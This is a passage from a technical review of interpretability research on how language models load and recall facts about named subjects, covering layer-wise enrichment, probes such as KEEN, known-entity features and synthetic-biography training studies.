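*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, examines how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

They found three stages. Attention in the first two layers (0 and 1) copies the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a vector from which a simple classifier can read the sport. Much later, a few attention heads carry the sport to the final position. In Google DeepMind's second post, a classifier built from the weights of one of these heads, in layer 16, identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes. It was already right for about 90% when applied after layer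 6. Removing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards made little difference, so the MLP layers do the lookup almost alone.

The lookup is difficult because neither half of a name is enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but the model shouldn't conclude that a Michael Duncan does too. If a basketball score f simply added up a contribution from each half, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

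When both real players score highly, at least one of the swapped names must too. The MLP layers therefore have to respond to the combination.

In their third post, Google DeepMind researchers reject the strong form of the simplest explanation, a single-step lookup in which each neuron (one row of W₁ with its matching column of W₂) responds to certain full names and adds every known fact about those people at once. Performance dropped significantly when they cut the links between the five MLP layers, especially those from layer 2 to later layers. If the lookup took a single step, the layers would work side by side and cutting these links would do no harm. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The researchers tested this with nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, disabling the neurons one at a time. How much a neuron mattered for one fact hardly predicted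 how much it mattered for another.

They also considered a two-stage process, in which the first MLP layers give every full name a distinctive code, whether or not the model has learned facts about the person, and later layers use that code to look up facts. This is at best partly true. If the process worked this way, a classifier should be unable to read the sport until the lookup begins, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones as early as layer 1.

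One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players, and disabling it raised the model's prediction loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But the team could not explain how the weights as a whole turn a name into a sport. They suspect that the layers amount to a large lookup table, with no meaningful intermediate steps to explain, because knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help anyone work out George Brett's.

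The result about Jordan's nine facts is the most relevant to weak enrichment. If different neurons load different facts, a model could load a player's sport but fail to load the year a team drafted him. Enrichment would then be weak for particular facts, not for the person as a whole. However, this evidence covers only one person, and disabling neurons one at a time can miss those that compensate for each other.

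### Freezing the subject's vectors

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied a wider range of facts in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it had answered correctly in one token. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

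They first looked for the earliest layer after which the name needs no further processing. They copied the vectors at the name's tokens after a given layer into every later layer, so these vectors stopped changing while the model processed the rest of the prompt as usual. When they froze the vectors too early, the model gave a useless continuation such as "The". The layer they were looking for was the earliest one at which they could freeze the vectors and the model still answered "German".

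They then searched for layers before that point that the model could do without. For this they used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", to which the model answers "English". The search works as follows:

1. Insert the embeddings of Merkel's name directly into a higher layer. In the skipped layers, put Gates's vectors at the name's position.
2. Find the highest layer for which the model still answers "German". In the paper's illustration, a jump to layer 5 gives "English" but a jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 is the first step of the route.
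3. Take the output of that layer and again jump as far as possible. In the illustration, the next step is layer 8.
4. Stop when freezing the latest output is enough to give "German".

Using Gates's vectors makes the test strict because, if later positions depend on information about the subject from a skipped layer, they get information about Gates instead, and the answer is likely to change.

Hochman and colleagues also ran the search without requiring the route to end by the layer they had found in the freezing test. This often turned up a second route for the same fact:

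| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Primary route: last layer, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Primary route: layers needed, on average | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Primary routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative route: last layer, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Alternative route: layers needed, on average | 8.5 | 9.5 |

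(The last layers count from zero. The numbers of layers needed leave out the embedding, which the paper counts as a step.)

Nearly all facts needed more than one layer. LLaMA's average primary route used 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers, and two thirds of its routes skipped no layers, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better than LLaMA. The method keeps or skips whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the attention heads or the MLPs in those layers load the attribute. This matters for Qwen in particular, because when Choe and colleagues restored attention outputs in a smaller Qwen model, the effect was concentrated in a single early layer.

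The freezing test also leaves open whether the frozen vectors contain "German", because it shows only that later positions can produce "German" from them. The vectors might hold just enough information to identify Merkel, with MLP layers at the final position supplying the language.

Two further results suggest that later positions use more than a finished attribute. When Hochman and colleagues kept the finished vectors in the later layers but put the other subject's vectors in all the earlier ones, LLaMA stopped giving the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Some of these failures may come from the misleading vectors, but others probably occur because later positions had already used the name before the model finished processing it. In about 15% of routes, correct information about the subject had to reach later positions in layer 0. The only information available to pass on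 in that layer is the embeddings of the name's tokens, so those positions must have been using the name itself.

### Are the alternative routes backups?

An alternative route might still produce the correct answer when the primary one fails. The layers are at least fairly flexible, since for about a third of the prompts in each model, the early steps of the primary route also worked with later steps of the alternative one.

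The depth of the alternative routes depends partly on the search, which always makes the longest jump it can. When the researchers reran the search with Merkel's own vectors repeated in the skipped layers instead of Gates's vectors, the alternative routes ended even deeper, at layers 17.7 and 20.9 on average, while the primary routes hardly changed. The evidence that alternative routes exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for their depth.

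It's also unclear whether these routes operate in normal runs. Hochman and colleagues point out that the deeper layers may not enrich the subject at all unless an experimenter intervenes, and that the routes could be remnants of training. Their experiments insert a clean vector into a deep layer. If an early layer failed in a normal run, the deep layers would instead receive a partly processed vector, and they might enrich it more or less effectively than a clean one. In GPT-2, removing ten early MLP outputs sharply lowered the attributes rate, so the remaining layers didn't make up for the loss. But the attributes rate is a broad measure, and a backup route might still supply a particular fact.

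*Too Late to Recall* describes three LLaVA models, which are language models further trained to accept images, whose later layers often fail to make up for what the early layers missed. Given a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, such a model recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, after the early MLP layers that could have supplied "Argentina". For each model, the researchers took 100 questions that it got wrong but that the original language model got right from the written name. Copying the original model's early MLP outputs for the name into the image model corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when the researchers chose the positions at random.

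This experiment supplies missing information to a model that is answering wrongly, which the patching test on enrichment errors could not do. But the copied outputs may contain the answer itself, so the correction doesn't prove that late recognition was the problem. A more direct test of timing copies the image model's own later vectors back into earlier layers, which gives those layers a subject that the model has already recognised. That corrected only 13%, no better than random placement. Pictures also differ from names, because the first layers receive vectors that don't resemble those of any word. Still, these models could identify the subject and often failed to recall the fact, so having more layers ahead doesn't guarantee correct recall.

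### Does the model need the full name first?

If the model had to assemble a complete name before loading facts, the name should be readable somewhere along the route. Hochman and colleagues tested this on nearly 2,000 multi-token names per model. They took the vector at the last subject token from each layer of the route and used Patchscopes, the method that produced the changing descriptions of Diana, to see whether the model would write out the full name. It did so for only 12.9% of primary routes in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen, and for 9.1% and 6.6% of alternative routes, respectively.

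This counts against the view that the model must first form a representation it could use to spell out the name. It is much weaker evidence that the model can skip combining the tokens, because a vector can identify a person without holding the spelling. The low rates may also be partly due to the method, since Morand and colleagues recovered up to 65% of names from other models of similar size or smaller by training a prompting vector for the purpose. Another possible reason is that primary routes end early, perhaps before the name becomes readable, but the even lower rates on the deeper alternative routes suggest that this doesn't fully explain the results.

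A model may not need the full name to recall some facts. "Merkel" alone probably suggests German, and many CounterFact questions have similar cues. The athletes' sports are a better test, since a surname such as Jordan fits many people. In that test, the MLP layers combined the two halves of the name and loaded the sport over the same few layers. As in GPT-2 XL, assembly and enrichment seem to overlap, so an error may not be clearly due to either one.

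### Building the answer after the subject

In a rival account, much of the recall happens at the end of the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, added noise to the relation's tokens and restored one internal output at a time. Restoring an output had the largest effect at the last relation token, which is also the final position in their prompts. Averaged over layers, it raised the probability of the right answer there by 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. In Llama-2 7B, the effect at the last relation token was only 0.06.

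They then collected 200 possible answers for each relation and used the logit lens to count how many appeared among the top 50 tokens at that position. In GPT-2 XL, the number rose until about layer 36 of 48, mainly because of MLP layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model gathers attributes of the relation there and extracts the answer from them.

If so, an answer might not depend on a rich subject vector, but the model still needs information about the subject from somewhere. *Summing Up the Facts* found that relation heads promote much the same answers whatever the subject is, and a list of countries doesn't identify the one Merkel comes from. The tracing experiment could not show how much the subject matters, because the noise affected only the relation.

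Liu and colleagues' editing experiments also suggest that the vector at the end of the prompt distinguishes subjects poorly. They changed facts in GPT-2 XL by altering how an MLP layer responds to that vector. Without an extra constraint, the change spread to other subjects, and the model rated the true answer about them as more likely than the newly inserted one in only 35.1% of cases, down from 78.6% before the edit. An established method that edits at the last subject token left this figure at 76.0%, but it did more damage to other facts about the same subject.

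Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that a thin subject vector can be enough. They fine-tuned four small models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then ran each model with the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others. When only the final position used the fine-tuned weights, the vectors at the actor's name could not contain the invented fact, because they came from the original weights, which had not been trained on it. The right co-star was still often among the five most probable tokens, especially in Gemma and Llama 3. The results were similar for invented actors, about whom the original model had no facts to load.

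In these cases, the final position needed only enough information to identify the actor in the prompt. Recall there also worked when the last token was unrelated to the relation, so the position where the model predicts seems to matter, not the relation's words. This recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In all four models, using the new weights at both the actor's name and the final position worked best, nearly matching the fully fine-tuned model. Facts learned from thousands of similar fine-tuning examples may also work differently from facts learned in ordinary training.

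In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) describe how Llama-2 7B processes "Mozart's mother is". Lower layers load features at Mozart's name that relate to both his mother Maria and his father Leopold. Deeper layers at "mother" and "is" combine these features with the relation and favour Maria. On this account, the model recalls facts at the later positions, but this depends on the features it has loaded at the subject.

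In at least some models, later layers could make up for a failure in earlier ones in time to affect the answer. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, replaced the vector at the subject with one from a prompt about a different subject. In Llama-3-8B, doing this in the early and middle layers nearly always changed the answer to match the new subject, but it stopped working at around layers 20 to 22. In the closely related Llama 3.1, the alternative routes end at about layer 14 on average, early enough for the final position to use the result. The relation starts to control the final position about ten layers before the subject does, which may help explain why wrong answers are so often of the right type.

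### Where loading could fail

Suppose a model completes the Merkel prompt with "Polish". An early layer may have failed to combine the two parts of her name, or it may have combined them well and a later layer added too little about her language. The layers could also have added enough information about her career but not about her language. Even then, the final position might have recalled "German" from her identity alone, so that recall must also have failed.

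The 1% rule can't separate these cases. It checks each MLP output for the right answer, but when layers build on each other, the layer that fails may not be the one where "German" would have appeared. An early layer might contribute only an intermediate result that the lens can't decode, and if that layer failed, the answer would be missing several layers later.

Hochman and colleagues' search can't find the faulty layer in a wrong answer either, because it checks which layers preserve a right one. A simple extension would test how much a single failure matters by taking a fact the model recalls correctly, disabling one layer of its primary route at the subject's tokens, and letting everything else run normally. If the model usually still answered correctly, backups would be working in a nearly normal run, and weak enrichment would probably require several layers to fail together. If the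 answer usually changed, one weak layer could be enough to cause an error.

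## Probes for how much a model holds about a subject

If weak enrichment causes errors, researchers should be able to predict them from the subject's vector before the model answers. They try to do this with a probe, a small regression or classifier trained on vectors at the last subject token. Probes predict fairly well how accurately a model will answer questions about a subject, but they may do so by detecting the subject's popularity or the form of its name rather than how many attributes the model has loaded. Even a good score doesn't show that the vector holds the particular attribute needed to answer a question.

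### Estimating accuracy from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024) made the most direct attempt to probe how much a model knows about a subject, in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each, covering 42 relations. The probe must predict the share of these questions that a model answers correctly. For example, Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for him is 0.67.

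The probe, called KEEN, works as follows:

1. Give the model the text "This document describes George Washington", with no question.
2. Take the vector at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up (layers 23 to 25 of 32 in Llama-2 7B).
3. Rescale each entry so that its values across subjects run from 0 to 1, and average the three vectors into one, z.
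4. Compute the estimate:

estimated accuracy = sigmoid( θ · z )

Here θ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of z, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared difference between estimated and measured accuracy. Gottesman and Geva trained the probe on 65% of the subjects, used 15% to choose settings, and tested it on the remaining 20%. These are the correlations with measured accuracy on the test subjects:

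| Predictor | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| MLP output, last layer | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Attention output, last layer | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Subject's vector (KEEN) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

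A correlation of 0.64 means the estimates account for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between subjects (0.64 squared). Even a perfect measure of the model's knowledge would not reach a correlation of 1, because five questions give only a rough idea of how much a model knows about someone. Probes on the first three layers did worse than probes on the upper ones, so KEEN seems to use information that the layers add, and not just the tokens of the name, as we would expect if it measures enrichment.

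KEEN also predicted the share of correct claims in biographies that two of the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 when trained for that task. A probe trained only on the questions reached a correlation of about 0.6.

The comparison with page views is less favourable to KEEN than the table suggests. This kind of correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so a few very famous subjects with enormous page views can distort it. For Vicuna's biographies, raw page views had a correlation of 0.37. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views, with a threshold, it rose to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. They report that KEEN stayed ahead in every other setting but don't give the figures. They also didn't test whether KEEN improves on a prediction that already uses the logarithm. In one later comparison, Cheang and colleagues tried to detect unassociated errors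 in Mistral, and page views scored 0.84 while a probe on the subject's vector scored 0.81.

KEEN's estimates may also depend on the kind of subject. Gottesman and Geva trained another version of KEEN on logit lens scores and looked at which tokens influenced it most. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the estimate, while fragments such as "imi" and "istol" lowered it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the fragments indicate gaps in the model's knowledge. But "Players" also indicates that the subject is probably a team or an athlete, and questions about a football club's sport or country are easy to guess. Pythia 12B correctly answered 67% of the questions about the Ghanaian politician Amin Amidu Sulemana, compared with an average of 35% for all subjects, and some of those answers could be guesses from his name. The results on biographies are some evidence against this explanation,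 since the biographies are all about people and KEEN worked at least as well on them.

### Changing what the model knows

Fine-tuning offers a better test, because it can change what a model has learned about a subject while the subject's name and page views stay the same. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time, and applied the original probe each time. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and KEEN's estimate rose by 0.18.

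Neither the spelling of a name nor its page views can explain that rise. But the model processed the name many more times during fine-tuning, so the probe may have detected greater familiarity with the name instead of new facts. Fine-tuning on text that repeats a name without stating any facts about its subject would help separate these explanations.

The training also made the model worse at questions about other subjects. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while KEEN's average estimate hardly changed, going from 0.46 to 0.49. To see whether the facts were still in the vectors, Gottesman and Geva copied the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between. This brought accuracy back to within about 0.01 of its original level on average. The recovery is surprisingly complete, since attention heads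 in only the last layer or two could have used the copied vectors. Still, it suggests that KEEN's estimates of what the vectors held were about right, and that most of the new errors came from later layers keeping the model from using that information rather than from weak enrichment.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

KEEN gives a single score without showing what it responds to. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for separate signals of recognition using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large fixed set:

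x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, b is a constant vector, and each activation a measures how strongly its direction is present in x. Training minimises the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty for every activation that isn't zero:

loss = ‖ x − rebuilt x ‖² + λ × (number of nonzero activations)

The penalty leaves most activations at zero for any given vector. Researchers call the directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a sentiment.

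Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the rest. For each feature, they then calculated a separation score at the last token of the name:

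separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of subject and picked the highest-ranked ones, which excluded features that recognise only players or only cities. In Gemma 2 2B, one chosen feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The scores peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

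The researchers tested whether these features affect the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the vector:

x_new = x + α d

These experiments used the chat versions of the models, which developers have trained to decline some questions. Adding the unknown-subject feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-subject feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but in some cases it replaced a refusal with an invented answer, as with Wilson Brown. Llama 3.1 behaved similarly, except that adding its known-subject feature didn't reduce refusals.

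The added vectors were about twice as long as the vectors they were added to, so the steering results may exaggerate what the features do in a normal run. Removing the direction from the weights avoids this problem, so its effect is better evidence that the model uses the feature when deciding whether to answer.

In an example with different strengths, a refusal replaced a guess. The unmodified Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, although he was an American basketball player. His German surname may have led to this answer. With α at 200, the model's output was a refusal, and with α at 700 it was a request for the correct spelling of his name.

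The Wilson Brown result matters for weak enrichment because it shows that a signal of familiarity can be present at a name without the attributes that normally accompany it. Adding the known-subject feature made the model treat Brown as familiar, but it didn't supply any facts about him, and there were none to supply. A probe that relied mainly on this signal would give him a high score.

The features also affect how much the later layers use the name. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-subject feature to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-subject feature to an unknown name increased it. Even if the model had loaded the right attribute, its answer could therefore depend little on the subject because the model represented the name as unknown. This effect varied between models. In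 Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-subject feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best feature did so in nine.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 commercial model of undisclosed size. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation made of 30 million features and traced how these features influence one another and the answer.

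When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers traced this to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when the model is answering a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

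Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and only strong interventions had interesting effects. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism, and they say their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

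This mechanism could fail for a name that the model recognises but enriches only weakly. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Haiku had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, for whom none of the known-answer features were active.

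In the Karpathy case, the model apparently recognised the name and associated it with deep learning. That was enough to suppress the refusal but not to identify a paper he had written, so the model named a well-known one from the same field. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test whether titles of Karpathy's real papers were available in the vector at his name, so we can't be sure that missing information caused the error. If they were available, this would be an extraction error.

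A chat model may recognise a name well enough not to refuse a question, but still lack the information to answer it correctly. It could recognise the handball player from the earlier example and answer "football", even though it would decline to answer about a completely unknown player.

The mechanism may explain why chat models decline some questions they can't answer and guess at others, but it doesn't explain why the information is missing. Base models haven't been trained to decline, so they usually guess in either case. Without the chat format, Haiku also guessed, completing a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

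### Is the probe reading the look of a name?

Names of well-known subjects differ from other names in ways unrelated to the attributes a model loads about them. For example, their tokens are easier to predict from one another. Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the features they found simply track this predictability on ordinary web text, and found correlations of at most 0.07. This is weak evidence that they don't, because each feature was active on fewer than 3% of the tokens, so the correlation over all tokens would probably have been small either way. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable tokens would have been more convincing.

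They also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs on which the unknown-subject feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Songs on which the known-subject feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-subject feature missed nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. New songs often share titles with older songs or have common phrases as titles, which may be why the feature missed some of them.

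Two recent studies control more carefully for how a name looks. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) replaced real subjects with invented ones whose names suggest a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. They counted how often samples of both kinds of name occurred in the Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the main part of the data, and the median invented name 0 to 2 times. A simple probe at the last token of the name distinguished real from invented subjects with an AUROC above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best at layers just before the middle.

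The probe could still be using traces of how another language model invented the names. This is less of a concern in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), which also used real but obscure subjects. Brzezinka tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. One measure was how widely activity spreads across the neurons in a single MLP layer. It separated famous from obscure subjects with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, without training on labelled examples. Name length in tokens separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68, and was no better than chance for writers and musicians.

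Together, these results make it unlikely that probes respond only to the form of a name. They don't rule out that probes respond to popularity, because famous subjects occur more often in training data and models have also learned more facts about them. None of these studies compares equally popular subjects about which a model has learned different amounts. Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment comes closest, since it holds page views constant, though not the number of mentions.

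Page views are also only a stand-in for mentions in training data. Researchers can count these mentions directly for models with public training data, such as OLMo. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such counts with the popularity that OLMo models attribute to people, places and other subjects. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) is more relevant to enrichment. It compares counts with how well a linear formula can compute an attribute from a subject's vector in OLMo and GPT-J, and reports that the models' vectors contain some information about how often terms occurred in training. Including such counts in a test of KEEN would show whether KEEN predicts accuracy better than mentions alone.

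### What the length of a vector can show

Another proposed sign of how much a subject's vector holds is its length. Cheang and colleagues linked the shorter vectors in unassociated errors to obscure subjects, and cited an earlier study for the claim that subjects mentioned more often in training have longer vectors. That study, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), instead examines what happens when a network receives inputs unlike its training data. Its main measurements of vector length use rotated images of digits and photographs with added noise.

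Kang and colleagues found that the signal from such inputs shrinks in the later layers of a network. The vectors line up less well with the directions that the weights amplify, so constants built into the network increasingly determine the output. The output then moves towards the best single prediction the network could make without any input:

f* = the constant f that minimises the average of loss( f, y ) over the training answers y

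For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern held for most of the shifts they tested, in eight image and text datasets, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a network.

This resembles what may happen when a subject contributes little to an answer and the model instead gives an answer typical of the relation. A rare name differs from a rotated digit, however, because a language model may have processed each of the name's tokens millions of times. The study doesn't measure mention counts, so it can't show that rarer subjects have shorter vectors.

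Probe results give another reason not to treat a vector's length as a measure of its content. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on vectors scaled to the same length, and they worked almost as well as probes trained on the original vectors. Probes given only the length performed close to chance. The study tested general concepts, not named subjects, so length might still carry some information about how familiar a subject is to the model. But the subject's attributes are more likely to be encoded in the vector's direction.

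### A familiar subject with a missing attribute

KEEN gives one score per subject, whatever the question. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might predict that a model will get 55% of its claims about Napoleon right, but not whether the model can name the military academy he attended. A question about a single fact doesn't show how much a model knows about the subject overall, because, as *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes, a model can recognise someone through one fact and fail to recall another.

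Brzezinka's results show how far familiarity and factual knowledge can diverge. A trained probe separated famous from invented subjects almost perfectly in all four models, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' answers about the 42 famous athletes were far less reliable:

| Model | Athletes described correctly, strict grading | Athletes described correctly, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
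| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

Each model gave five answers per athlete, and all five had to pass. The strict grading also failed some answers only because they had been cut off, so the lenient figures are probably fairer. Even with lenient grading, the smallest model could reliably describe only 6 of the 42 athletes, although its activations clearly distinguished famous names from invented ones. Small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. This is roughly what one would expect if a name is recognised but weakly enriched. It could also happen if the models had loaded the real achievements but failed to extract them, which Brzezinka didn't test.

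These models also almost always guessed, whether or not they recognised the name. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. Srinivas and colleagues similarly found that Pythia models strongly favoured specific answers, even for invented subjects and even when a vaguer but correct alternative, such as "his hometown", was available.

Predicting which answers about familiar subjects will be wrong is much harder. In Brzezinka's 11B model, a probe separated correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.93, but results varied across models and grading rules. In one case, the probe scored below what probes trained on shuffled labels can reach by chance. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed worked better in some cases, with an AUROC of up to 0.87 where the spread of MLP activity failed.

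Ferrando and colleagues found a more specific warning sign at one of the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, where the model has access to both the subject and the relation. In a small Gemma chat model, a feature at that token separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. But some of the wrong answers were about unknown subjects, so the feature may also partly reflect familiarity with the subject.

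A probe for one attribute would be more informative about weak enrichment than a score for the whole subject. Google DeepMind researchers built one such probe, a classifier that reads an athlete's sport from the name, but they used only athletes whose sport the model got right. Running the same classifier on athletes whose sport the model got wrong could show whether the right sport was already in the vector. If it was, the model had loaded the sport and failed to use it. Not finding it would be less conclusive, because the vector might hold the sport in a form the classifier can't read.

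## Facts that are missing and facts that are not loaded

Weak enrichment can have two causes. A fact is missing if the model's weights don't contain it, and not loaded if the weights contain it but the subject's name alone doesn't bring it up. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on rare facts, similarly distinguishes knowledge that a model loses in training from knowledge that it keeps but can't access when it answers.

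Looking only at the subject's vector doesn't separate the two causes, because the right answer is absent from it in both cases. Both should also be more common for obscure subjects. They predict different results when the model gets more than the bare name:

| | Missing fact | Unloaded fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the vector at the name | Absent | Absent |
| Model continues a passage it read in training | Wrong, unless it guesses well | Right |
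| Model first recalls related facts | Rarely helps | Often helps |
| Remedy | Training on the fact | More context, reasoning, or training text that ties the fact to the name |

It is easier to show that a fact is not loaded than that it is missing. One correct answer that is unlikely to be a guess shows that the weights hold the fact, but no number of failed prompts proves that the fact is missing.

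### Invented biographies

Researchers who write the training text themselves know exactly which facts a model has had a chance to learn. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They drew each attribute independently at random, except the employer's city, which the employer determined. They then used a program to write a six-sentence biography of each person, beginning, for example, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996".

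They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which city Forger was born in. They tested it on questions about the other half. The model had trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model learned to recite the texts almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the same texts 1,350 times, also failed. Varying the text made a great difference:

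| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trace the failure to what the model can use to predict each attribute. In a fixed biography, the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Together these details identify the person, so the model can link the employer to them instead of to the name. It can then complete the biography, but it can't answer a question that contains only the name, because the question lacks those details.

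They tested this with linear probes on the last layer's vectors, plus a small trained adjustment to the embeddings. They trained one probe to predict the employer from several points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, its accuracy stayed below 3% until just before the employer appeared, then jumped to nearly 100%. With five wordings in random orders, accuracy was nearly 100% from the first point, before the text gave any attributes.

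Repeating the name also helped. In biographies with five wordings and a fixed order, the probe predicted only 5.5% of employers at the first point, but 98.1% when every sentence used the person's full name instead of "she" or "he".

Another probe received only the name. Its accuracy across the different versions of the training text closely followed the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. This is probably the clearest demonstration of unloaded facts, since the same model could recite them but couldn't produce them from the name.

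However, the name-only probe read the last layer at a token placed after the name, not the middle layers at the last subject token. A high score shows that the model can retrieve the attribute from the name, but not that early MLP layers load it at the name. A low score is more informative about weak enrichment, because fine-tuning on thousands of questions should have taught the model to use the attribute if it had been available at the name.

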